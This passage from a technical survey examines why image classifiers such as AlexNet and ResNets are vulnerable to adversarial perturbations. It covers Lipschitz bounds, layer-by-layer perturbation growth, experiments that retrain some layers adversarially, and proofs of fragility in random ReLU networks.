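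This arithmetic predicts no errors for noise of 0.1, as observed. If every image were 1.6 from a wrong answer, it would also predict almost no errors for noise of 0.3. The observed 5% error rate probably occurs because some images are closer than average to a wrong answer, and because noise can move an image into any of nine wrong classes.

Szegedy and colleagues interpreted the failure of random noise differently, describing adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling is unlikely to find. They suggested that these pockets might be dense, like the rational numbers, with some near almost every test image. For a ReLU network they cannot literally be dense, because every image with a positive margin has a certified radius above zero.

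The results can also be explained without small pockets of wrong answers. One of the models in the same experiments was a linear classifier with light weight decay, and its average perturbation was 0.062, almost the same as the two-layer network's 0.058. With only two classes, a linear classifier's wrong answers fill an entire half of the space, not a small pocket. Random noise misses this region because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. A linear function also has the same slope at every distance, so special behaviour at small scales cannot explain its fragility.

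Another of their experiments compares perturbations of the same size in different directions. They split the MNIST training set in half, trained a network on each half, and scaled up the perturbations found for the first network to a root mean square of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of the test images altered this way, while Gaussian noise of the same size raised its error only from 2.1% to 2.7%. The steep directions of the two networks must therefore overlap considerably.

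On AlexNet, Zou and colleagues compared the steepest local direction with 1,000 random directions for each of the 50 images. At the step length where moving in the steepest direction first changed the network's answer, and at somewhat greater lengths, most random directions left the answer unchanged. So the direction computed at a single point is still useful for changing the answer at distances where the slope along it has fallen far below its starting value.

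Studies that sample only random directions can easily make a network look smooth. Aghdam, Heravi and Puig, in *Explaining Adversarial Examples by Local Properties of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), perturbed the inputs of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and a residual network at distances of up to 20. They found slopes mostly below 1 and concluded that the networks usually bring adversarial examples closer to the original image. But they generated these "adversarial" examples from random noise. They also rescaled the inputs and outputs separately before computing the slopes, so a slope below 1 does not mean that distances shrink. Their measurements of how class scores vary with the direction of the noise are more informative. The scores hardly depended on direction at the smallest distance they tried, but at a distance of 10 most of the networks gave very different scores in different directions.

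### How steep the task requires a network to be

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that when two training images of different classes lie very close together, any classifier that gets both right must have a large Lipschitz constant, because its output has to change over a short distance. The distance between classes therefore sets a minimum slope, and a network is steeper than its task requires only if its slope exceeds that minimum.

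Let D be the smallest distance between two images of different classes, and suppose the classifier has a margin of at least M on both. Along the straight line from one image to the other, the difference between the two classes' scores falls from at least M to at most −M, so its slope must reach at least 2M/D in magnitude somewhere.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that this slope is also enough. In their construction, the score of each class depends only on the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class. Rescaled to a margin of M, it is

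score of class i = −(M/D) · (distance from x to class i).

At an image of class i, the score of class i is 0 and every other score is −M or lower. No score changes faster than M/D per unit of distance, so the difference between two scores changes no faster than 2M/D. The predicted class therefore stays correct up to a distance of D/2 from every image.

An adversarial perturbation of length h that overturns a margin M shows that the score difference has a slope of at least M/h. Dividing this by 2M/D gives

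D / (2h),

the factor by which the network is steeper than a classifier with the same margin needs to be. The margin cancels, so the comparison doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Yang and colleagues measured D on four datasets, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images. They measured distance as the largest change in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument above also works for this distance. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, and its images here are 64 × 64 pixels. The last two columns give the test accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way, before and after a gradient-based search for perturbations of size h. The MNIST row is for the smaller of two networks.

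| Dataset | D (training images) | h | D / (2h) | Accuracy | Accuracy under search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 1.5 | 95.9% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 3.4 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 18 | 93.5% | 7.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the search changed every correct answer, so near each of these images the network is at least 3.4 times steeper than its margin requires. On Restricted ImageNet, the factor is at least 18 for most images. These factors are conservative because D is the distance between the closest pair of images in the whole dataset. A CIFAR-10 image is on average 0.48 from the nearest image of another class, and using that distance instead would raise the factor to 7.7. The ordinary networks are steeper than their task requires, but the proved excess is a factor of 1.5 to 18, far below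 the thousands or millions one might expect from product bounds.

The classes are far apart mostly because any two images are far apart in pixel space. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell (from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10). But the average distance from an image to the nearest one with another label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. A larger dataset could contain closer pairs of images from different classes. Test images were no closer to the other classes than training images were, which suggests that such pairs are rare.

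The existence of a gentle classifier does not guarantee that training will find it. Yang and colleagues showed that standard architectures can represent one, at least around the images in the datasets. When they included the test images in training, their networks kept at least 99.9% accuracy under the search on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Without the test images, robust training did much worse. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs tasks that separate whether a robust classifier exists from whether it can be learned. In these tasks, the sign of one input always equals the label, so a linear classifier can learn to be perfectly accurate from that input alone. A perfectly robust classifier also exists for each task, but it has to apply the task's own labelling rule to the other inputs. A robust classifier may therefore not be learnable, even when one exists and high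 accuracy on new data is achievable.

Yang and colleagues also measured local slopes. For each test image, they searched within distance h for the largest ratio of the total change in the outputs to the largest change in any colour value, then averaged these ratios over the images. On CIFAR-10, the average was 426 for the ordinary network and 13 for the smoothest robustly trained one. On Restricted ImageNet, the averages were 32,229 and 201.

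The last pair looks so large partly because of how distances are measured. Changing every colour value of a 64 × 64 image by 0.005 counts as a distance of 0.005 here, but the Euclidean distance is 0.55. Summing the absolute changes of nine outputs can also give up to three times their Euclidean length. Together these effects can make the slope up to 333 times larger, so the 32,229 guarantees only that the average Euclidean slope is at least about 97.

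### Measurements on larger and newer networks

For networks trained on all of ImageNet, even a lower bound takes a lot of computation. The matrix of derivatives at one image has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and there are about 1.2 million training images. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing this matrix for every image takes almost as much computation as training the network. They did it once, for a ResNet18. The largest local constant was about 220 in a typical random sample of 50,000 images and 262 in a typical sample of 400,000. The second figure is about 6% below the maximum over the full training set, so that maximum is close to 279.

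These figures apply to normalised inputs. The usual ImageNet normalisation divides each colour value by about 0.225, so the steepest slope for pixels between 0 and 1 is roughly 1,200. If the network were that steep everywhere, a margin of 10 would guarantee that the predicted class stays the same up to a distance of 0.006, equivalent to changing a single colour value by one and a half steps. AlexNet's local constants of 0.2 to 1.6 become 51 to 408 on the same scale, but they describe the output of the last convolution, not the class scores.

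A maximum over training images could miss steeper places elsewhere. To check, Khromov and Singh averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest local constants. The constants at these averages were larger overall than those in the training set, but by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with two inputs, they covered the whole region with a million points and found a maximum slope of 144, compared with 136 at the training points. The steepest places lay along the boundary between classes, close to the training data. For a ResNet50, the largest slope they measured was about 40 orders of magnitude below the product bound, so even a large sampling error would hardly narrow the gap.

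Slopes measured between pairs of training examples are lower than those computed from derivatives, as they were for AlexNet, but the difference can be small. On MNIST1D, a simplified digit dataset with 40 inputs, the largest local Lipschitz constant of a small ReLU network was between 1.4 and 2.2 times the largest slope between two training examples throughout training. At the end of training, they were 19.4 and 8.8. The difference between two examples is far more likely to have a large component in a steep direction with 40 inputs than with 150,000 pixels.

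Researchers have measured the slopes of individual operations in transformers as well as whole networks. Nair changed the attention scores in three image transformers (86 to 632 million parameters) by various amounts and measured the slope of the softmax. The slope stayed below 1/2 for every size of change, across all layers, heads, tokens and 100 images. The softmax's proved constant already guarantees this, and we can infer little from it about how steep a whole attention layer is.

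*When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) estimated slopes of about 4.4 for AnyGraph and 20 for GFT, two pretrained models that process graphs (networks of linked items, such as products bought together). The estimates varied little between datasets and did not grow with the size of the graph. According to the paper, this stability suggests that the estimates are close to the true constants on such data.

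That conclusion doesn't follow, because each estimate is the largest slope among only 30 random directions. Suppose a model has 784 inputs and its output changes along only one direction. The best of 30 random directions would typically have about a twelfth of its length along that steep direction, so the estimate would be about twelve times too low. The estimate would also be similar at every point, because in many dimensions random directions all have similarly small components along the steep one. A short gradient-based search from the same points would give a much stronger lower bound.

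## Whether instability begins at the first layer

Szegedy and colleagues concluded from their layer bounds for AlexNet that "instabilities can appear as soon as in the first convolutional layer". If that layer makes a network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, engineers could protect the network by repairing a small part of it. But the layer's bound, 2.75 in the final version of the paper, is poor evidence that instability begins there, because one can change the bound without changing the network's answers. Experiments that follow perturbations through the layers or retrain only some layers provide better evidence.

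### What a bound of 2.75 allows

The bound means that the first layer multiplies the length of any change to the image by at most 2.75. The changes it stretches most need not be the ones that alter the network's answer. An adversarial perturbation of length 2.5, roughly the average for AlexNet, has a length of at most 6.9 after the first layer. Whether 6.9 is large depends on the normal size of the layer's output and on what the later layers do with the change.

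The first layer also has the smallest of the eight bounds. It had the largest in the early version of the paper, so the remark about the first layer fitted those numbers better.

Szegedy and colleagues warn that large upper bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, but say that small bounds guarantee there are none. The second claim is true when the bound covers the whole network and is small compared with the margin, but not when it covers only one layer.

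### Moving steepness from one layer to another

Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. So if we multiply the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, a plain ReLU network still computes the same function. For example, 3 · max(0, 2x + 1) and 0.3 · max(0, 20x + 10) are equal for every x.

Suppose a plain ReLU network has the same layer norms as AlexNet, starting with 2.75 and 10. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 changes these two norms to 27.5 and 1. The opposite rescaling changes them to 0.275 and 100, so the first layer shrinks every change in its input to less than a third of its length. All three networks give the same outputs and have the same adversarial perturbations. Repeated rescaling could give any one of the eight layers a norm of 792,792, the product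 of all eight original norms, and the other seven a norm of 1. A single layer's constant is therefore not a property of the function the network computes.

Changing the pixel units is the same kind of rescaling, applied before the first layer. If pixels range from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the bound of 2.75 becomes 0.011.

If a normalisation layer follows the first layer, we can rescale the first layer's weights without adjusting the next layer's. Making a convolution's weights 10 times larger also makes the mean and standard deviation that batch normalisation stores during training 10 times larger. Dividing by that standard deviation cancels the factor of 10, apart from the small effect of ε. Layer normalisation cancels it in the same way. The first convolution of ResNet18 has a norm of 15.91, but it could be 1.59 or 159 and the network would compute almost the same function, so only a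 bound on the convolution and its normalisation together is meaningful.

### Relative growth

A fairer measure divides the change in a layer's output by the size of that output. If f_l(x) is the output of layer l for the image x, and r is the perturbation, the relative change is

E_l = ||f_l(x + r) − f_l(x)|| / ||f_l(x)||.

Multiplying a layer's whole output by 10 multiplies the numerator and denominator of E_l equally, so E_l stays the same. A perturbation grows in this sense if E_l increases from one layer to the next.

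A perturbation's size relative to the signal can grow by a factor larger than the layer's norm. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has norm 3. It maps the input (1, 10) to (3, 5) and the perturbation (0.1, 0) to (0.3, 0). The perturbation is 1% of the input's length before the layer and 5.1% of the output's length after it, so its relative size grows about fivefold. This growth exceeds the norm because the layer shrinks most of the signal while stretching the perturbation. Dividing the matrix by 10 lowers its norm to 0.3 but leaves the relative growth unchanged.

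The first layer of an image network can turn a small relative change in a pixel into a large relative change in its output, even with modest weights. Many first-layer filters detect edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels. If two neighbours have brightness 0.50 and 0.51, the difference is 0.01. Raising the brighter one to 0.52 changes that pixel by about 2% but doubles the filter's output.

Relative change isn't a perfect measure either. In the edge example, much of the growth comes from removing the brightness that both pixels share, and subtracting a constant from every pixel before the first layer would have a similar effect. Relative change also depends on how individual neurons are scaled. Suppose two neurons output 1 and 10, and a perturbation raises the first output by 0.1, which is a relative change of 1% in the pair of outputs. If we multiply the first neuron's weights and bias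 by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function, but the outputs are now 100 and 10, the change is 10, and the relative change is 10%.

### Following perturbations through the layers

Random noise often shrinks as it passes through a network. For example, a filter that averages nine pixels can leave a smooth area of an image almost unchanged while reducing independent noise to a third. Aghdam and colleagues measured slopes with random noise and found that they were mostly below 1. Because they rescaled the inputs and outputs, these slopes are closer to a relative measure than to a Lipschitz constant. They also compared only the network's input and output, so their results can't be used to tell which layers, if any, amplify the noise.

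*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) compared random and adversarial perturbations layer by layer in Inception v3, an ImageNet network. It computed E_l with sums of absolute values instead of Euclidean lengths and averaged it over 30 images. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. The adversarial perturbation grew progressively through the layers and ended up far larger than the random one.

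Liao and colleagues also showed that shrinking a perturbation in the pixels may not help. They trained a second network to clean the attacked images before Inception v3 classified them. It reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew through the layers until, at the top, it was almost as large as without cleaning. They then trained the cleaner to reproduce Inception v3's final scores for the clean image instead of its pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the cleaned images had a larger pixel error than the attacked ones. The direction of a change to the first layer's input therefore matters more than its size. The 69.2% does not measure robustness against an attacker who knows about the cleaner, because they designed the attacks against networks without it.

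Other researchers found the fastest growth near the input. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) computed the relative change, which they call the perturbation-to-signal ratio, in CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a program searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image, and the network learns from the perturbed images. The gap in this ratio between the two kinds of network widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that.

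Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. For each layer, they measured how similar its representations of each pair of images in a batch were, did the same for the attacked versions, and used CKA to score how well the two sets of similarities agreed. In ordinary networks, the score stayed high for up to the first third of the layers and fell almost to zero by the last. They tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

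These two results are compatible. A perturbation can grow tenfold, from 1% to 10% of the activation, and still be too small to disturb the overall arrangement of the images much. CKA detects a perturbation once it is large compared with the differences between images, which can happen many layers after the perturbation grows fastest.

Studies also disagree about what the early layers output. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, took activations at random positions in 1,000 images and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together. In ResNet50, clean and attacked images already had substantially different distributions after the first block, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. CKA could miss such a difference because it subtracts the average activation first. If an attack shifts every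 image's activations by the same amount, the clean and attacked points separate on a plot, but CKA remains exactly 1. Nobody seems to have checked whether this explains the discrepancy.

### Retraining some of the layers

A more direct test is to train different parts of a network differently. Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, trained the whole network, then reset some modules and retrained them while keeping the rest fixed. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network lost its robustness when just the first two modules were retrained with ordinary training. Adversarially retraining only the late modules of an ordinary network did not make it robust. When they went layer by layer through ResNet18, the first layer gave the largest single gain, but no layer dominated, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. They concluded that retraining the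 early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness.

Siddiqui and Breuel's results on ImageNet were less clear-cut, as the middle modules also played a large part. They suggest that this is partly because the first modules contain few of the network's weights. On the full ImageNet, they tested only one architecture, ResNet50, and used a faster, single-step form of adversarial training.

Bakiskan and colleagues ran similar experiments on CIFAR-10, moving the line between the early and later parts of the network one layer at a time. The table gives their ResNet's accuracy under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The layer counts leave out the 1 × 1 convolutions on the shortcuts. In the first column of results, the early part comes from ordinary training and the rest is then trained adversarially. In the second, the early part comes from adversarial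 training and the rest is then trained in the ordinary way. In the third, the later part comes from ordinary training and the early part is then trained adversarially to fit it.

| Convolutions in the early part | Ordinary early part, adversarial rest | Adversarial early part, ordinary rest | Ordinary rest, early part retrained adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
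| 5 | 43.1% | 1.4% | 13.6% |
| 9 | 17.5% | 12.5% | 29.8% |
| 13 | did not learn | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| 17 | did not learn | 45.1% | 49.1% |

An ordinary first convolution lowers the network's robust accuracy by less than one percentage point if the other layers can adapt to it, and an adversarially trained first convolution adds no robust accuracy if the rest of the network is ordinary. Neither result fits the idea that the first layer is the main source of the instability. Much of the loss in the first column occurs between the fifth and ninth convolutions, where accuracy falls from 43.1% to 17.5%.

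These figures also conflict with the claim that adversarial training of the early layers is necessary. The first five convolutions correspond roughly to Siddiqui and Breuel's first two modules, and training them ordinarily lowered accuracy by only about five points. In the last column, accuracy kept rising well beyond the seventh layer. Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. Siddiqui and Breuel trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Bakiskan and colleagues' network with five retrained convolutions had barely learned the task, classifying only 17% of clean images correctly.

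Bakiskan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the early layers matter more, and another of their experiments supports this. They took an adversarially trained network, reset one layer, and retrained that layer with ordinary training while keeping the others fixed. Replacing the first convolution lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 14.1%, while replacing the last layer lowered it only to 45.1%. When they retrained the reset layer adversarially instead, accuracy stayed at about 48%, so the reset itself did not cause the drop. But several other early convolutions were as sensitive as the first. In the ResNet, replacing the third lowered accuracy slightly further, to 13.4%. In a VGG network with 42.5% robust accuracy, replacing the first convolution lowered it to 11.6%, and replacing the second lowered it to 2.1%.

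The first convolution can therefore break a robust network, but only if the later layers cannot adjust. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that helps explain why. If we judge a layer by the best classifier that could follow it, any layer that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as perfectly robust, because later layers can undo whatever it did. Only layers that discard information can fail this test. The intermediate layers of convolutional networks usually have many more outputs than the image has pixels, so we learn almost nothing about them from this test. Wang and Cullina make it informative by projecting a layer's output onto a smaller number of random directions before asking how well a classifier could do.

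Bakiskan and colleagues' other main argument for the early layers relies on the loss under attack, which measures how confidently wrong the network is. Training the first five convolutions adversarially and the rest normally lowered this loss from 38.1 to 19.8, but accuracy was still only 1.4%. When a network is this confidently wrong, the loss is close to the gap between the top wrong score and the correct one. Halving all the scores would roughly halve the loss without correcting any answers, so a lower loss is weak evidence of robustness.

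Normalisation layers complicate the comparison further. Zeise and Vlaar, in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, also trained parts of networks adversarially, and they emphasise the batch normalisation layers. In Bakiskan and colleagues' experiments, single convolutions mattered more. Robust accuracy was 34.9% after ordinary retraining of the first batch normalisation layer and 14.1% after ordinary retraining of the first convolution. Both findings could be right, since a batch normalisation layer has only two learned numbers per channel and could have a large effect for its size, even if a convolution's effect is larger.

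### Where a repair works and where the fault lies

Several other studies report that changes to the early layers help most. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) reports that adding adversarial noise to the first few hidden layers of VGG16 (fewer than four) during training improved robustness, but that adding it to more layers did not keep improving it. *DeepProv* (2025), which presents a method for repairing trained networks, reports that repairing one layer gave about 85% of the improvement from repairing all of them, averaged over several models. Repairs to early layers gave the largest gains, with up to 77% more accuracy under attack.

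An early result from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper points the other way. They trained a small digit classifier on adversarial examples for the input and for each layer's output, and found those for the higher layers significantly more useful. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone. But they measured this error on ordinary digits, not adversarial ones, and described the comparison between layers as an initial observation.

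In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claim for the early layers, that the first two may be solely responsible for amplifying perturbations. Their evidence is the largest single weight in each layer's filters, which they treat as a Lipschitz constant when changes are measured by the largest change in any one value. The correct constant for a single filter is the sum of its absolute weights. If a filter has nine weights of 1, brightening every pixel by 1 changes its output by 9, although its largest weight is 1. The largest weight also changes when we rescale a layer, so it has the same problem as the bound of 2.75.

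In their second, more informative experiment, they rounded the activations after one part of a network to a coarse grid, which can erase small changes. In a ResNet18 with mild adversarial training, rounding after the first convolution raised accuracy under a strong attack from 19.4% to 24.5%, while rounding after any later part gave at most 19.9%. But that attack ignored the rounding, and accuracy was only 20.8% when the attack took it into account. In a wider network, rounding after the first convolution did not help even against the attack that ignored it.

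The first layer can learn to make a network more stable. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the filters of ordinary and robust networks and found that robust ones consistently form first-layer filters that partly remove perturbations. The largest differences they found were in the first layer and the deepest layers.

Reducing instability by changing one layer doesn't show that the instability began there. Every later layer depends on the first, so a filter at the first layer can protect the rest, including layers that would greatly amplify the perturbation. Liao and colleagues' cleaner worked even earlier, on the pixels, and raised Inception v3's accuracy from 14.4% to 69.2% without changing its weights. If the place where a repair works were where the instability began, this result would mean that it began before the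 first layer.

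## Mathematical explanations of why networks are steep

A network's steepness could come from the number of its inputs, the random weights that training starts from, noise in the labels, or the training method. Mathematicians have proved results about each of these, mostly for networks much simpler than AlexNet.

### Many inputs, each changed a little

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a function doesn't have to be very steep or strongly curved to have adversarial examples. Take a linear score w·x with n inputs. If no input may change by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

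ε (|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. If m and ε stay fixed, this grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

For example, suppose an image has 150,528 values, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 1/255, one step in an ordinary image file. The score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. The Lipschitz constant is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. The score moves by more than this because the change to the image has a Euclidean length of 1.5. A change of that length is invisible when it is spread over so many pixels.

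Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close to linear because designers choose components such as ReLU partly for being easy to train, which favours linear behaviour. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear around an image. The method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel up or down by ε, following the gradient's sign. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this raised the error of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, whose neurons output the largest of several linear functions, to 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, the error of a convolutional maxout network reached 87%.

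These results show that the gradient's direction stays useful over a long step, but they are weaker evidence that the slope stays the same. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves a digit a distance of 7, more than four times the average length of the perturbations that Szegedy and co-authors found by search on a different digit network. A step that long can succeed even if the slope falls a lot along the way.

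### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score w·x also grows with the number of inputs, n. If it grows in proportion to n, the perturbation's share of the score stays constant, and extra dimensions don't make the classifier more vulnerable. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added some noise, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbations needed to make them misclassify 99% of the test digits had length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

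Whether the score grows like n depends on how the weights line up with the image. When a digit is enlarged, each stroke covers more pixels, and these pixels all contribute with the same sign, so the score grows like n. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, most contributions cancel and the score grows only like √n. In the example with 150,528 inputs, pixels with a root mean square of 0.5 would give a typical score of 0.01 × 0.5 × 388, or 1.9, and a perturbation that moves the score by 5.9 in the opposite direction easily reverses its sign. The argument from dimension therefore applies to scores that add up many unrelated contributions, but not to the score of an enlarged digit.

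Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and weights the right half evenly. An image reaches the classifier's boundary only when the 5,000 pixels in its right half turn grey, a distance of 35, and by then it looks halfway between the classes to a person too. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples. They also noted that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise. The linear account doesn't predict this difference.

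Another argument, based on dimension, applies to any classifier, linear or not. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of inputs, and a flat boundary cuts the sphere in half. An input's distance from the boundary then has approximately the same distribution as the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so about half of the inputs lie within 0.67 of the boundary, even though each has length √d, which is 388 for d = 150,528. By the isoperimetric inequality, any other boundary that divides the sphere into equal halves has at least as many inputs within a given distance of it.

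Montanari and Wu (2022) observe in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that this argument explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient is enough to find them. The argument also assumes that the inputs fill the sphere. But the image classes that Yang and colleagues measured have wide gaps between them, and a boundary that runs through the gaps can stay far from every image.

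### How random layers treat a perturbation

Training usually starts from random weights, commonly with variance 2/n in a square layer of n ReLU neurons. On average, such a layer preserves the size of its input and the size of a tiny perturbation to that input.

A small change r to the layer's input changes each of the n neurons, before the ReLU, by a weighted sum with variance (2/n)||r||², so the squared length of the change is 2||r||² on average. The ReLU then removes the change in every neuron that is off. Flipping the signs of all the weights into a neuron switches it between on and off but doesn't alter its squared change before the ReLU. Both sets of weights are equally likely, so the ReLU halves the squared length on average, bringing it back to ||r||².

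A typical perturbation therefore keeps its size through any number of such layers. But each weight matrix has a norm of about 2.83, so the upper bound for ten layers, found by multiplying their norms, is 2.83¹⁰, or about 33,000.

The true Lipschitz constant lies between these extremes. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, studied networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each, and one output. The hidden weights have variance 2/N and the output weights have variance 1. If one input changes by a tiny amount t, each hidden layer's output changes by a vector of length about t, and the output weights turn this into a change of about t in the score. The gradient therefore has d entries of size about 1. Its length, which is the slope in the steepest direction, is about √d, or 28 for an MNIST digit, while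 the slope in a random direction is about 1.

Geuchen and colleagues proved that in networks with one hidden layer, the slope is not much steeper than this at any input. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant lies between √d / 5.7 and a fixed multiple of √d, whatever the width or the biases. For deeper networks, they proved a lower bound of √d / 4, assuming that the biases have symmetric distributions and the width is at least a fixed multiple of dL². Their upper bound on the average constant still contained the factor (2√2)^L, the rate at which the product bound grows with depth.

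Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, removed this factor. For very wide networks without biases, they proved that the Lipschitz constant is, up to a fixed factor,

√( d · ln(eL) ).

Increasing the number of hidden layers from one to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8, and increasing it to a hundred multiplies it by 2.4. In such networks, almost all of the product bound's growth with depth is slack.

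Adding biases to a network cannot lower its Lipschitz constant. Biases are negligible compared with very large inputs, so the network's slopes between distant points approach those of the same network without biases. For common bias distributions, Dirksen and colleagues proved an upper bound of order √d · (√L + √ln N), which grows far more slowly than the product bound.

The result without biases requires very wide layers, with N at least a constant multiple of dL⁶ ln(eL). For 784 inputs, this is about 85,000 neurons per layer with two hidden layers and 2.6 billion with ten, multiplied by a constant whose value is unknown. Geuchen and colleagues divide all their bounds by √d when the variance of a layer's weights depends on its number of inputs, which is the more common choice. The Lipschitz constant is then of order 1 for any number of inputs.

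Removing the ReLUs from a network can raise or lower its Lipschitz constant. Replacing both ReLUs in |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with the identity gives x − x = 0, so the constant falls from 1 to 0. Geuchen and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer, the ReLU network's constant is at least half that of the linear network. With two hidden layers, the ReLU network can be constant when the linear one is not, for instance if the second layer's ReLUs output zero for every input.

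### Why random networks have adversarial examples

A Lipschitz constant of order 1 is enough to make a random network fragile, because its scores are small compared with the length of its inputs. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest derivation. Their network has k hidden neurons with an activation function ψ:

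f(x) = (a_1 ψ(w_1·x) + … + a_k ψ(w_k·x)) / √k.

The vectors w_i are random with length about 1, each a_i is 1 or −1 at random, and the sign of f(x) is the answer. The input x has length √d.

1. Each w_i·x is roughly a standard normal variable, and the random signs make the k terms partly cancel. The score f(x) is therefore of order 1. For ReLU, its average square is 1/2.
2. The gradient is a similar sum of the vectors w_i, and its average squared length for ReLU is also 1/2.
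3. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the function is nearly linear there.
4. A step of length |f(x)| / ||∇f(x)|| against the sign of the score brings it to about zero. This length is of order 1, and a slightly longer step flips the answer.

The perturbation is therefore about 1/√d times as long as the input. For an input of AlexNet's size that is 1/388, ignoring constants. The perturbations that changed the trained AlexNet's answers were about 1/100 as long as the image, which is only about four times larger.

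The third step concerns smoothness at small scales. The gradient changes gradually if ψ is smooth, but with ReLU it jumps whenever a neuron switches, so Bubeck and colleagues had to treat distances far below 1 separately. The proof works because the jumps are small in total when the network is wide. Such a network has almost the same slope at a distance of 1 as at a millionth, so its fragility doesn't come from anything special at tiny distances. In the trained AlexNet, by contrast, the slope had fallen far below the local constant by the distance at which the network's answer changed.

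For ReLU, a step along the sum of all the a_i w_i also works. This direction does not depend on the input, so an attacker can use it on most images. Researchers had already found such universal perturbations for trained networks.

Daniely and Shacham proved the first result of this kind with short perturbations in 2020, for networks whose layers shrink rapidly. Several papers then relaxed the assumptions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to more layers. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width by proving near-linearity only along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves, rather than in every direction. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), Daniely and Mehalel covered convolutional networks. They split the input into waves, as in the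 calculation of a convolution's norm, and showed that, with high probability, a random convolution's singular values all lie between two fixed constants.

| Proof | Network | Width | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shacham | fully connected, fixed depth | shrinks quickly from layer to layer | ReLU |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers | less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also well above d | ReLU or smooth |
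| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, fixed depth | layers not too different in width | ReLU |
| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, two or more layers | grows with d, at any rate | almost any |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, fixed depth | may not grow much from layer to layer | smooth, not ReLU |

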